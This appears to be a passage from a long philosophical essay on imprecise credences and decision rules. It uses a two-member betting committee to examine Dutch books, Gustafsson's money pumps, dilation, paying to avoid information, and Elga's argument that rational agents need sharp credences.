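The bookie must know no more than the members do, or else they must treat his offers as evidence, as the players in the hats puzzle should. The number of bets must also be finite, because infinitely many individually favourable bets can add up to a certain loss, even for a single agent with sharp credences.

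### Lowest prices and the status quo

The unanimity rule has two parts, a test for bets and a default for when the members disagree. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory of the test in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In his terms, an agent's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price the agent will pay for it, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which the agent will sell it. For a $25 ticket on H, the committee's lower prevision is Ann's valuation, $5, and its upper prevision is Bob's, $20.

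Lower previsions "avoid sure loss" if no finite set of purchases at those prices is certain to lose money, where selling a gamble counts as buying the opposite side. A basic theorem is that they avoid sure loss exactly when at least one probability function gives every gamble an expected value no lower than its lower prevision. Ann's function meets this condition for the unanimity committee, which never pays more for anything than she thinks it is worth. The any-member committee buys at Bob's valuation and sells at Ann's. No function can meet the condition for it, because the function would have to give H a probability of at least 0.8 and at most 0.2.

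An agent that hardly ever bets can easily avoid sure loss. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) represents complete ignorance about a hypothesis as a prior probability anywhere between 0 and 1. A committee with a member for each of those probabilities would pay nothing for a ticket on the hypothesis, however large the prize. Walley therefore also requires an agent's prices to be consistent with one another. For example, an agent that will pay $5 for one gamble and $5 for another should be willing to pay at least $10 for the pair. A unanimity committee meets this requirement. It will pay up to $5 each for $25 tickets on H and on not-H, and up to $25 for the pair. The $15 gap between the separate prices and the price for the pair is why it can refuse a sure gain when the tickets are offered separately.

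The default comes from the economist Truman Bewley. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), an agent prefers one option to another only if every probability function in its set gives the preferred option a higher expected value, and it gives up its status quo only for something it prefers. Such an agent's preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The committee, for example, is not indifferent between Bet B and nothing. If it were, an extra dollar would make it prefer Bet B, but Ann expects Bet B to lose $5 and would still veto it with a dollar added.

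Economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether rational preferences must be complete. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) names Bewley, Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who have argued that they need not be. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) points out that Bewley's preferences and the "justifiable" preferences behind the any-member rule each always satisfy at least one of completeness and transitivity. The unanimity committee gives up completeness. The bookie could lead the any-member committee through a cycle of choices because that committee gives up transitivity instead.

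An agent of Bewley's kind can look stubborn. Ann and Bob's committee will pay no more than $5 for the $25 ticket, but once it owns the ticket, it will not sell for less than $20. Psychologists call this pattern the endowment effect and have usually treated it as a mistake. *Choices without preferences* (2025) offers a rational explanation, based on incomplete preferences, for both this effect and people's tendency to keep the status quo.

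For the unanimity rule to avoid sure loss, the default must also be to keep what the committee already holds. Suppose a supplier can write contracts that take effect unless the committee votes unanimously to cancel them, like subscriptions that renew automatically. He sends the committee Bet C, and Ann blocks the cancellation because she expects C to gain $5. He then sends Bet D, and Bob blocks the cancellation because he expects D to gain $5. The committee now holds both bets and is certain to lose $5. It followed the unanimity rule each time, but because the default was to take the bet, one member's vote was enough to commit the committee to it.

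### Gustafsson's money pump for incomplete preferences

A trader might still take money from an agent with incomplete preferences by offering swaps that the agent has no preference against. Suppose the committee has $1. The trader offers to sell it Bet B for the dollar, and then offers to take Bet B back without paying anything for it.

| Swap | Ann expects | Bob expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 for Bet B | −$6 | +$9 |
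| Bet B for $0 | +$5 | −$10 |
| Both swaps | −$1 | −$1 |

Suppose the committee may make any swap that its members do not unanimously oppose. It may then exchange $1 for Bet B and give up Bet B for nothing, which leaves it with nothing when it could have kept its dollar. Under the unanimity rule, Ann vetoes the first swap. If the committee already had Bet B, Bob would veto the second.

These swaps follow a pattern that Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) calls the Single-Souring Money Pump. A souring of an option is a slightly worse version of it, as $0 is of $1. Wlodek Rabinowicz discusses an agent who is undecided between two rankings that match Ann's and Bob's. He thinks neither swap is irrational by itself, since one of the rankings supports it, but making both is irrational, since both rankings put $1 above $0.

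Gustafsson disagrees. He argues that if a sequence of choices is irrational, one of the choices must be irrational, because otherwise there is no moment at which the agent should have done something else. When the trader offers to take Bet B back, the dollar is already gone, and the agent does not prefer Bet B to nothing. Giving up Bet B then can't be the mistake, so the mistake must have been giving up the dollar. And since the rationality of a choice should not depend on what the agent actually does later, giving up the dollar is irrational even if the agent then keeps Bet B. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent does not give up an option if it would then face a choice between a soured version of that option and something it does not prefer to the soured version.

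An agent that takes this precaution keeps its dollar. The pump was a poor way to make money in any case, since the agent might stop after one swap and leave the trader without Bet B. But Gustafsson then designs a pump that exploits the precaution itself. Suppose the committee has $2 and knows that it will receive the following offers, one at a time, until it accepts one or has refused them all:

1. Give up $1 and keep the other.
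2. Give up both dollars.
3. Exchange the $2 for Bet B.
4. Exchange the $2 for Bet B and a debt of $1.

Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last offer. An agent with the committee's incomplete preferences has no preference between $2 and Bet B with a debt, so it might accept offer 4. At offer 3, it can have Bet B without the debt. Refusing might leave it with the debt and could not lead to anything it prefers to Bet B, so it accepts as a precaution. At offer 2, it therefore faces a choice between nothing and Bet B. It has no preference between these, so it might give up both dollars. At offer 1, refusing might leave it with nothing and could not lead to anything it prefers to $1, so it accepts as a precaution and pays $1, when it could have kept its $2 by refusing all four offers.

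If the agent still has no preference when the terms change by many dollars, the trader can add more rounds at the beginning and charge a large sum to go away. Ann and Bob disagree about exchanging Bet B for any amount between a loss of $5 and a gain of $10, which is a wide enough range for the trader to do this.

But the unanimity committee keeps its $2. Ann would veto offers 3 and 4, because she expects Bet B to lose money. Both members know this, so they know that refusing offers 1 and 2 will cost them nothing. The pump works only if the agent thinks it might accept offer 4, and Ann's veto rules that out.

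Gustafsson considers a similar reply, in which the agent has a rule for resolving such deadlocks and is certain that it will follow the rule. He answers that the argument for taking precautions does not depend on what the agent expects to do. Certainty would help only if breaking the rule were irrational, and he denies this because he thinks that a choice should depend only on the options still available, a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability. The unanimity committee violates this principle because, given a choice between Bet B and nothing, it keeps whichever it already has.

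The essay *there are no coherence theorems* objects that money-pump arguments for completeness rely on a substantive assumption that is probably false. It also distinguishes the claim that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy it. In Ann and Bob's case, the questionable assumption is Decision-Tree Separability. A person who resolves to keep what she has may change her mind when the offer comes, but Ann needs no resolve to vote against Bet B because she thinks it is a bad bet. Her own preferences are complete, and only the committee's have gaps. Gustafsson can still say that the committee as a whole is irrational because its choice between two options depends on which it already holds, but the committee doesn't lose any money to the trader by choosing this way.

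### News that drives Ann and Bob apart

Evidence can also divide members who agree. Someone tosses a fair coin and covers it, and the committee can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Both members, Ann and Bob, value the ticket at $50. Ann has credence 0.2 in an unrelated proposition, U, and Bob has credence 0.8. They then learn whether the coin "matches" U, meaning that it landed heads if and only if U is true.

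Ann thinks U is probably false, so if the coin matches U, she thinks it probably landed tails. Her credence in "heads and U" is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, and her credence in "tails and not-U" is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The coin can match only in those two ways, so when she learns that it does, her credence in heads becomes 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Bob's becomes 0.8 by the same calculation. If they learn instead that the coin does not match, Ann's credence in heads becomes 0.8 and Bob's becomes 0.2.

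| What the members know | Ann's credence in heads | Bob's credence in heads | Lowest value of the ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | $50 |
| The coin matches U | 0.2 | 0.8 | $20 |
| The coin does not match U | 0.8 | 0.2 | $20 |

This is dilation, in which credences that agreed spread apart whichever piece of evidence arrives. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). It looks strange if we treat the committee as a single agent, whose credence in heads is exactly 0.5 today and will certainly range from 0.2 to 0.8 tomorrow. Roger White argued in 2009 that such foreseeable changes violate the Reflection Principle, roughly the idea that people should already have the credences they expect to have once they know more. Neither Ann nor Bob violates it individually, because each thinks the coin is equally likely to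 match or not, so each one's expected future credence in heads is 0.5.

Now suppose the committee follows the maxmin rule and considers each offer without thinking about later ones. A dealer offers it the ticket for $45, and it buys, because both members value the ticket at $50. After the news, the lower of the two members' values is $20, so the committee accepts the dealer's offer to buy the ticket back for $25. It has lost $20, however the coin landed and whether or not the coin matched U.

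Under the unanimity rule, the committee also buys the ticket for $45, but one member always vetoes the sale. If the coin matches U, Bob now values the ticket at $80, and if it doesn't, Ann does. The committee keeps the ticket, so it gains $55 if the coin landed heads and loses $45 if it landed tails.

Dilation also defeats the repaired any-member rule, under which members lose their vote once the committee accepts a bet they opposed. Ann and Bob both approve of buying the ticket, so both keep their votes. If the coin matches U, Ann votes to sell for $25, and if it doesn't, Bob does. Whichever of them votes to sell has approved both trades, yet the committee is certain to lose $20. The unanimity rule gives better protection because Ann must approve every trade, whatever the evidence, so she can't initially expect the trades to lose money overall.

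### Paying to avoid information

A maxmin committee that thinks ahead would not buy the ticket for $45, because it would foresee selling at a loss. But suppose it already owns the ticket, which it now values at $50, and knows it will sell for $25 once it hears whether the coin matches U. It would then pay nearly $25 not to hear the news. If avoiding the news costs $1, the committee pays, although it could have kept both the ticket and the dollar by hearing the news and refusing to sell. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits Seidenfeld with first showing, in 2004, that the maxmin rule can require an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

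Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that many other rules have the same fault. They begin with a patient who must choose between three procedures, each of which will either cure her or kill her. One is well studied and has a 50% chance of success. The other two are new. Exactly one of them would work, but nobody has any idea how likely each is to work. If the patient prefers the well-studied procedure to each of the new ones, she is averse to ambiguity.

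The coin and U can play the same roles. Four tickets each pay $100 if they win: one on heads, one on tails, one on U and one against U. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers the heads ticket to the ticket on U, and the tails ticket to the ticket against U. No sharp credence in U would support both preferences, since U and not-U cannot both be less likely than heads on a fair coin. The maxmin committee has both preferences because it values the two coin tickets at $50 each and the other two at $20 each.

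Suppose the agent will learn whether the coin matches U. If it matches, the heads ticket pays exactly when the U ticket does, and the tails ticket pays exactly when the ticket against U does. If it does not match, the heads ticket pays exactly when the ticket against U does, and the tails ticket pays exactly when the U ticket does. Elga and Gustafsson assume that once an agent has learned something, it compares options only by what they pay in the cases that remain. They then ask how the agent would compare the tails ticket with the ticket against U if it learned that the coin did not match. Its preferences are complete, so one of the following must hold:

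- It prefers the tails ticket. It must then also prefer the U ticket to the heads ticket, because those pay the same as the tails ticket and the ticket against U respectively. If it had learned that the coin matched, it would have been indifferent between the U ticket and the heads ticket. So its original preference for the heads ticket over the U ticket will disappear whatever it learns.
- It thinks the ticket against U is at least as good. If it had learned that the coin matched, it would have been indifferent between them. So its original preference for the tails ticket over the ticket against U will disappear whatever it learns.

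In either case, there are options X and Y such that the agent prefers X to Y today but knows that after the news it will think Y at least as good as X. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal, and they use it to build a money pump. The agent starts with X and a debt of $1. It can hear the news for free and then choose whether to swap both X and the debt for Y, or it can pay another $1 to keep X without hearing the news. If it hears the news, it will swap, because Y will seem at least as good as X and therefore better than X with a debt. Today, however, it prefers X with a debt of $2 to Y. (If $1 is too much for this to hold, a smaller amount will do.) So the agent pays to avoid the news and ends up with X and a debt of $2, when it could have had X and a debt of $1 by hearing the news and declining to swap.

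For the maxmin committee, X can be the heads ticket and Y the U ticket. Today the committee values the heads ticket with a $2 debt at $48, and the U ticket at $20. After the news, it would still value the U ticket at $20, but it would value the heads ticket with a $1 debt at only $19.

An agent that doesn't look ahead would not pay to avoid hearing the news, but Elga and Gustafsson describe another money pump that exploits it. As in the dealer's trades at $45 and $25, the agent trades something it has for X, and after the news trades X for a worse version of what it had at the start. This pump works on agents that treat every offer as the last and on agents that make a plan without asking whether they will stick to it.

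The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after it learns anything, and that it does not change its mind about how good the outcomes are. The agent must know this about itself and know which choices it will face. It must also choose rationally at every point it can reach without choosing irrationally, and predict that it will do so. Unlike many backward-induction arguments, Elga and Gustafsson's does not require the agent to expect to choose rationally after a mistake. It also does not assume Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same result in some case, the agent's preference between them should not depend on what that result is. Many defenders of ambiguity aversion reject that principle, so an argument that relied on it would not persuade them.

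These assumptions cover many kinds of agents, including those that follow the maxmin rule, those that weigh outcomes by numbers that need not add up like probabilities, and those that assign probabilities to probabilities. The argument also covers ambiguity-seeking agents, because their preferences have the same pattern with the coin and U exchanged. Defenders of such agents can most plausibly object to the assumption that the agent makes a fresh decision after the news. A "resolute" agent, which carries out its plan even if it later prefers something else, could decide today to keep the heads ticket and then do so. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that there are many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability.

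Elga and Gustafsson do not claim that their argument reaches agents with incomplete preferences, such as Bewley's. It starts from preferences that the unanimity committee lacks. Ann values the U ticket at $20 and Bob values it at $80, so the committee doesn't prefer the heads ticket, which both value at $50, to the U ticket. Completeness matters again after the news. If the coin does not match, Ann values the tails ticket at $20 and the ticket against U at $80, and Bob's values are the reverse, so neither of the two possibilities in the proof holds. For agents like this, they refer to Gustafsson's separate case for completeness, in his 2022 book and a later paper, *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness*. The book's strongest pump, the series of four offers, fails against Ann's veto.

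The unanimity committee would not pay $1 to stop before hearing the news in Elga and Gustafsson's pump either. By the argument from iterated expectations, each member expects that any swaps the committee later accepts will raise the value of its holdings or leave it unchanged. Both members would therefore vote to hear the news for free.

The members might pay to avoid news that would lead one of them to veto a purchase, though. Suppose the committee owns nothing, and the dealer will offer it the heads ticket for $45 tomorrow, after it hears whether the coin matches U. One member will then value the ticket at $20 and veto the purchase. Both members know this today, and both expect a gain of $5 if the committee buys the ticket without hearing the news, so both would vote to pay $1 to avoid hearing it. The ticket then costs them $46, when they could have bought it for $45 by hearing the news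 and voting for the purchase anyway. This is not a Dutch book, because the committee still makes $54 if the coin landed heads, and both members expect to gain $4 overall. If the dealer will sell the ticket today, before the news arrives, they can save the dollar.

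## The two-bet argument against the unanimity rule, and the replies

A committee whose members all have a veto never accepts a sure loss, but Ann and Bob's committee also turns down a sure $5 by refusing both Bet A (lose $10 if H is true, win $15 if it is false) and Bet B (win $15 if H is true, lose $10 if it is false). Elga thinks such a refusal is enough to show that an agent is not perfectly rational. He has in mind a single person with imprecise credences, but his argument applies equally to a committee.

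### Elga's premises

The agent learns in advance that someone will offer it Bet A and then, straight afterwards, Bet B. Between the two offers it gains no evidence about H, loses none, and doesn't rethink the evidence it has. It cares only about money and values every dollar equally. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A perfectly rational agent in this position accepts at least one of the two bets.
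2. Anyone who thinks that a perfectly rational agent can have imprecise credences owes an account of which choices those credences allow.
3. Every such account either allows the agent to refuse both bets or is unacceptable for some other reason.
4. So a perfectly rational agent has sharp credences.

The first premise rules out refusing both bets, but it does not require the agent to take both, since Ann would rather have A alone and Bob would rather have B alone. No opinion about H can justify refusing both, because taking both leaves the agent $5 better off than refusing both whether H is true or false, and the agent can see this from the start. Elga admits that he has no further argument for this premise. He asks readers to imagine someone who cares only about money, knows exactly which bets will be offered and still refuses both.

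Elga's conclusion allows people to disagree, because he accepts that the same evidence may permit several credences, provided each is sharp. He can therefore call both Ann and Bob perfectly rational and still object to the committee that tries to act on both opinions at once.

Permissive rules allow an agent to take or refuse any bet on which its probability functions disagree, so they allow it to refuse A and then B. Isaac Levi saw that his own theory could have this consequence and accepted it. He thought that anyone who lets rational people have indeterminate opinions must accept it too, and that denying it would make our judgments too rigid over time. Teddy Seidenfeld held that someone who would bet neither on an event nor against it at odds of 1:2 may be rational.

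### Four ways to avoid refusing both

A strict rule picks one credence from the range and requires the agent to bet according to it. Under the midpoint rule, someone whose credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 bets as if it were 0.45, so she will pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. Elga objects that if her evidence is too thin to determine a single credence, it is strange for it to determine an exact price. Lennertz (2022) asks in what sense the number she must always act on is not her credence.

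The midpoint rule has a second fault, which Sarah Moss pointed out and Elga acknowledged in his errata. He had said that people who follow the rule bet just like people with sharp credences, but they may not. Suppose a committee has three members, and each gives a different horse in a three-horse race a credence of 0.8 and the other two horses 0.1 each. The committee's credence in each horse runs from 0.1 to 0.8, so it will pay up to 45 cents for a $1 ticket on any of them. A bookie can sell it all three tickets for nearly $1.35, and only one of them will pay. (Ann and Bob are safe from this, because the midpoint between two probability functions is always another probability function.)

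Under the narrowing rule, an agent who acts keeps only the credences that support her action. If her range is 0.1 to 0.8 and she refuses Bet A, it shrinks to 0.6 to 0.8, and she then accepts Bet B. Elga replies with the case of a woman whose credence in rain is so imprecise that she could reasonably wear either an uncomfortable rain poncho or a suede jacket that water would ruin. Under the rule, choosing the poncho makes her confident of rain, and choosing the jacket makes her confident of a dry day. Her choice is not evidence about the weather, so it should not change her opinion.

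A committee can narrow without anyone changing their mind, by taking away Ann's veto when it refuses Bet A against her wishes. Bob will then accept Bet B for the committee. The repair to the any-member rule was similar, in that outvoted members lost their votes. Removing Ann's veto avoids the poncho objection, but it makes the committee's answer to Bet B depend on what happened earlier. Elga attacks the two remaining proposals for this same dependence.

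The planning rule says that an agent who refuses Bet A must also form a plan to accept Bet B, and then carry it out. The sequence rule says that each refusal is permissible by itself but that the sequence of two refusals is not. Against both, Elga describes Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. In the first situation she has refused Bet A and is now considering Bet B. In the second, nobody ever offered her Bet A. Her beliefs about the rain are the same in both, and so are the amounts she would gain or lose by taking Bet B. Elga concludes that rationality must ask the same of her in both, yet the two rules allow her to refuse Bet B only in the second. (The original paper swaps "first" and "second" when it applies this case to the sequence rule, so that Sally seems to complete a bad sequence in the situation where nobody offered her Bet A. The errata correct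 the slip.)

A defender of planning may say that Sally has a reason to take Bet B in the first situation, because refusing would break her plan. Elga answers that if Sally dislikes breaking plans, she cares about something besides money, which the case rules out. If she doesn't dislike it, he thinks a rule against breaking plans is about as plausible a requirement of rationality as a rule against breaking mirrors.

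### Foresight saves the maxmin rule

Elga originally included the maxmin rule among those that can allow an agent to refuse both bets. He withdrew the claim in 2012, after a long correspondence with Seidenfeld and a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. The table uses Ann's and Bob's credences to show why.

| What the committee ends up with | Ann expects | Bob expects | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
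| A and B | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| A only | +$10 | −$5 | −$5 |
| B only | −$5 | +$10 | −$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A maxmin committee that has taken Bet A adds Bet B, just as it did when Bet A was a gift. If it has refused Bet A, it also refuses Bet B, because B alone has a lowest value of −$5. A committee that foresees this takes both bets, because taking A will lead to a sure $5 and refusing A will lead to nothing.

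Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, considers whether the case of Sally also counts against this committee, which accepts Bet B after A but would refuse it alone. She thinks it does not, because Bet B alone is risky, while adding it to A makes a gain certain, so an agent that cares about its lowest expected value faces a different choice each time. And if the committee has refused A, it treats B as it would if nobody had offered A, which is all that Sally's case requires.

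Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also point out that maxmin takes both bets. They argue more broadly that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that without them an agent with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably over time. Elga's defenders can answer that his example already makes the sequence as easy as possible, since the agent knows both offers in advance and nothing changes between them. Elga replied to the point about maxmin that the rule can require agents to pay to avoid information. This is a fair complaint about maxmin, but it differs from his original one.

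### Foresight does not save the unanimity committee

Suppose now that Ann and Bob each have a veto and look ahead, voting for whatever they expect to leave the committee best off after later votes. If the committee already holds A when B is offered, Ann vetoes B because she expects $10 from A alone and only $5 from both bets. If it doesn't hold A, she vetoes B because she expects it to lose $5. Bob can predict this when the committee votes on A. He vetoes A because approving it would leave the committee with A alone, which he expects to lose $5. The committee ends with neither bet, although both members would have preferred to hold both.

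Offering B first only swaps Ann's and Bob's roles. Bob would later veto A, so Ann would veto B.

The maxmin committee does better because at each step it considers only the more pessimistic member's figure. Once it holds A, it takes B because Bob fears holding A alone, and Ann's hope of $10 has no influence. Under the unanimity rule, Ann can act on that hope by vetoing B.

Ann would like to promise Bob that she will vote for B if he votes for A. If he believed her and she kept her word, each would expect to gain $5. But once the committee held A, Ann would expect to lose $5 by voting for B, and Bob knows this. Better foresight only gives him more reason to distrust her. To get the $5, the committee has to vote on both bets together before it accepts either. Taking both would win unanimous support, as long as nobody could reopen the decision after the first bet.

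If the offers were repeated, Bob could enforce the promise himself by vetoing every future Bet A once Ann had broken her word. Breaking it would gain her an extra $5 once, but she would forgo $5 in every later round. Keeping her word is therefore at least as good for her if, after every round, there is at least a 50% chance of another. This doesn't work when the bets are offered only once, or when both members know which round will be the last.

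### Was refusing both ever an option?

Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* questions Elga's first premise. Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, but the agent never chooses between those two options. When offered A, it decides only whether to accept A, and its answer to B remains open. When offered B, it has already decided about A. Neither refusal therefore violates a principle against choosing dominated options. The same defence is available to the unanimity committee, because it never voted on the two bets together.

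Chandler then proposes a weaker version of the premise, which requires the agent to accept at least one bet only if she also meets some conditions on self-knowledge. She must know her own credences, be certain that her opinion of H will stay the same and that she will choose rationally next time, and both remember what she has chosen and expect to remember it.

The maxmin rule satisfies this version. If the agent's lowest credence in H is above 0.4, all her probability functions favour Bet B, so she will take it if she refuses A. If her lowest credence is 0.4 or less, the lowest expected value of refusing A is at most zero. Accepting A is worth at least $5 on every function, because she can then accept B as well, or decline B if all her functions make A alone worth more than $5. She therefore accepts A. The committee falls under this second case because Ann's credence is 0.2.

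Permissive rules fail even the weaker version. Chandler proves this for the rule that allows any option with the highest expected value on at least one probability function. To illustrate the proof, suppose an agent has both Ann's and Bob's probability functions and thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse Bet B, whether or not it accepts Bet A. By Bob's credence, accepting A is worth $0, the average of $5 and −$5, while refusing A is worth $5, the average of $10 and $0. The rule therefore allows the agent to refuse A. It then allows the agent to refuse B too, because B has a negative expected value by Ann's credence. Looking ahead doesn't prevent the agent from refusing both bets, because the rule doesn't settle what it will do about B.

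Chandler's extra conditions do not excuse the unanimity committee. Ann and Bob know each other's credences, remember their votes and correctly predict what will happen, yet they still refuse both bets. Their only remaining defence is that nobody put the two bets together to a vote. That is a good defence unless either of them could have proposed such a vote.

### Looking forward but not back

Most defenders of imprecise credences want a permissive rule, and maxmin isn't one. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, looks for a permissive rule that survives Elga's argument. He finds three demands in it:

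- Imprecision: the rule must not make an agent with imprecise credences choose exactly like some agent with sharp ones.
- Acceptance: the rule must not allow an agent who knows that both bets are coming to refuse both.
- Separability: the rule must ask the same of someone who has refused Bet A as of someone who was only ever going to get Bet B.

The unanimity rule meets the first and third of these demands but fails Acceptance.

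Sud noticed that Separability stops an agent from taking past refusals into account but not from looking ahead. Under his rule, Forward Looking, the agent lists the sequences of present and future choices that are best according to at least one of its probability functions. It must make a choice that begins one of these sequences. If one choice guarantees a listed sequence, whatever the agent may permissibly do later, the agent must not make a choice that could lead to an unlisted one.

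For an agent whose credence in H covers the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, taking A alone is best at 0.2, taking B alone is best at 0.8, and taking both is best at 0.5, where each bet adds $2.50 in expected value. If the agent accepts A, it will end up with A alone or with both bets, each of which is best at some credence in the range. If it refuses A, it may go on to refuse B as well, and refusing both is never best. So it must accept A, and may then accept or refuse B.

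Ann and Bob's committee cannot use this rule as it stands, because neither member has an intermediate credence. Ann ranks accepting A alone first and Bob ranks accepting B alone first, so no member ranks accepting both bets first. Accepting A therefore no longer guarantees a sequence on the list, and the rule allows the committee to refuse A and then B. Although members with intermediate credences make no difference to a vote on a single bet, adding a third member with a credence of 0.5 here would mean that Forward Looking required the committee to accept A.

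Sud proves that if an agent of this kind faces a finite series of choices, each between two bets on the same proposition, it always ends up with a sequence on its original list. Sud takes the last choice on which the agent's functions disagree and finds the credence at which the two options are equally good. Every choice that Forward Looking permits is best at that credence. Here Bet B comes last and breaks even at a credence of 0.4. Bet A is worth $5 at that credence, so the agent must accept A. If B came first and A last, the relevant credence would be 0.6, and the agent would have to accept B instead. Which bet the agent must accept thus depends on the order of the offers. Some readers found this objectionable, though Sud does not.

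Another objection involves twins. Annie will decide on Bet A, and then her twin Anjali will decide on Bet B. Anjali has the same credences as Annie, cares only about how much money Annie gets, and will leave all the winnings and losses to her. The possible results are the same as when Annie makes both decisions, but Forward Looking now allows Annie to refuse A, because the second choice isn't hers. Sud replies that people judge the two cases differently and don't feel the twins would be irrational to refuse both bets. If he is right, the more Ann and Bob's committee resembles a pair of twins rather than one person, the less the lost $5 counts against anyone's rationality.

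Forward Looking fails in a harder problem that Sud presents as a game show. Michael chooses Door 1, 2 or 3, then Door 4, 5 or 6, and keeps what is behind both. His credence in H spans the whole interval from 0 to 1.

| Door | If H is true | If H is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +$9 | +$5 |
| 2 | +$5 | +$10 |
| 3 | +$8 | +$7 |
| 4 | +$4 | −$4 |
| 5 | −$4 | +$4 |
| 6 | +$2 | +$2 |

In the second round, each door is best at some credence in Michael's range, so he may choose any of them. Whichever door he chose first, he may end up with a combination that is certain to pay less than another. Door 1 followed by Door 5 pays $5 or $9, while Door 2 followed by Door 6 pays $7 or $12. Door 2 followed by Door 4 pays $9 or $6, while Door 1 followed by Door 6 pays $11 or $7. Door 3 followed by Door 5 pays $4 or $11, also less than Door 2 followed by Door 6. Sud concludes that his rule escapes Elga's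 original argument, but that a more elaborate series of choices can repair the argument.

### Changing one's mind

Moss defends some people who refuse both bets. On her view, as Lennertz describes it, what people should do depends on which precise credence they identify with, and their imprecise credence does not determine which one that is. She reaches this view by analogy with moral dilemmas. A woman might refuse Bet A while identifying with a credence of 0.8, then change her mind and refuse Bet B while identifying with 0.2. Mahtani reports that Moss's most convincing examples have features associated with a real change of mind, such as a long gap between the choices or signs of psychological effort.

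Mahtani accepts these examples but replies that Elga's case need not have these features. Refusing both bets still looks irrational when they come in quick succession and concern something nobody would agonise over. The defence also seems to excuse too much, since it would cover someone who identified with 0.2 when Bet C arrived and with 0.8 when Bet D arrived, and who therefore accepted both and lost $5 for certain. Nor does it fit the unanimity committee, whose members hold the same two opinions throughout and would cast the same vetoes if the offers came a second apart.

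Mahtani objects to replies that rely on foresight because they assume that the agent can predict how she will respond to Bet B, and people with imprecise credences typically can't. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain in London at midday on a distant New Year's Day runs from 0.1 to 0.8. If a bookie offers her a $1 ticket on rain for 45 cents, she may buy it on a whim, but she could easily have refused. If he comes back five minutes later to say the betting slips have blown away and everyone must choose again, she may give a different answer. After refusing Bet A, she would face much the same decision about Bet B, which amounts to buying $1 tickets for 40 cents each, so she can't predict her choice and reason backwards from it.

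Mahtani argues that an acceptable rule has to allow for this instability and still explain why refusing both bets is irrational. Maxmin with foresight doesn't allow for the instability, and permissive rules don't explain the irrationality. The planning and sequence rules might do both if they apply only when a person treats her choices as parts of a plan or sequence, but they still need an answer to the case of Sally.

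Elga's own view, that rationality requires sharp credences, also faces a difficulty. If having sharp credences guarantees stable betting, then his view implies that nearly everyone is irrational in the everyday sense of the word. If it doesn't, then the requirement fails to explain what is wrong with refusing both bets.

Mahtani concedes in a note that unstable betting is typical of imprecise credences but not essential to them, and defenders of foresight can use this concession. Someone could adopt a fixed policy, perhaps maxmin, for bets that her evidence leaves undecided, and her choices would then be predictable. A committee with a written voting rule is even more clearly predictable, because Ann and Bob will refuse to buy or sell a $1 ticket on H at 45 cents however often the bookie asks. Bob can therefore rely on his prediction that Ann will veto Bet B, but that prediction leads him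 to veto Bet A.

### Sticking to a plan

Philosophers such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend resolute choice by pointing to situations in which people who keep to their plans satisfy their desires better than people who don't. A standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is selfish and very good at reading faces, and will take him to town only if he can tell that the hitchhiker will pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker will have nothing to gain by paying. If he would then refuse, the driver leaves him in the desert.

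Ann is in a similar position. If Bob could see that she would vote for Bet B as planned, he would vote for Bet A, and the committee would make $5. But he can see that she would reconsider, so he doesn't vote for Bet A, and the committee makes nothing.

Elga does not attempt a full answer to resolute choice, but he endorses Michael Bratman's objection that a resolute agent seems to worship plans. Bratman adapts this from J. J. C. Smart's charge that some moral theories amount to rule worship, because they require people to follow a rule even when breaking it would plainly do more good.

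The objection is stronger against Ann than against Sally. If Sally refuses Bet A and then sticks to a plan to take Bet B, she does nothing that all her probability functions oppose, since some of them favour B. The plan only settles a question that her credences left open. But Ann's credence gives Bet B an expected loss of $5, and if she were resolute she would have to vote for it anyway.

Ann does have one reason to follow through that Sally lacks, because someone else relied on her. Many people think that a promise to another person binds in a way that a private plan does not. But if Ann cares only about the money in the shared purse, breaking a promise does not in itself matter to her. A binding vote on the pair of bets still works in that case.

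### Is a refused sure gain as bad as a sure loss?

By the standard behind Elga's first premise, passing up a sure gain is as bad as accepting a sure loss of the same size, just as a shopper who forgets to use a $5 voucher is as much worse off as one who overpays by $5.

But offers of a sure gain are likely to be rarer. A bookie has a reason to look for committees that will accept both C and D, whereas few people will deliberately offer a committee both A and B, since they would lose $5 if it accepted. The pair is more likely to come from two outsiders who disagree. Someone who thinks H likely might offer A, and someone who thinks it unlikely might offer B. The unanimity committee then misses the profit it could have made by accepting both. How much profit it misses overall depends on how often such outsiders come along.

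Jonathan Weisberg finds another difference, in an argument that Sud summarises. An agent with sharp but incoherent credences is committed to calling each of several bets fair, although together they guarantee a loss, so its opinions contradict each other. Someone with imprecise credences may have no view on whether Bet A is fair, so her refusals don't commit her to anything false about A and B together. The same is true of the unanimity committee, whose members both think the pair is a good deal.

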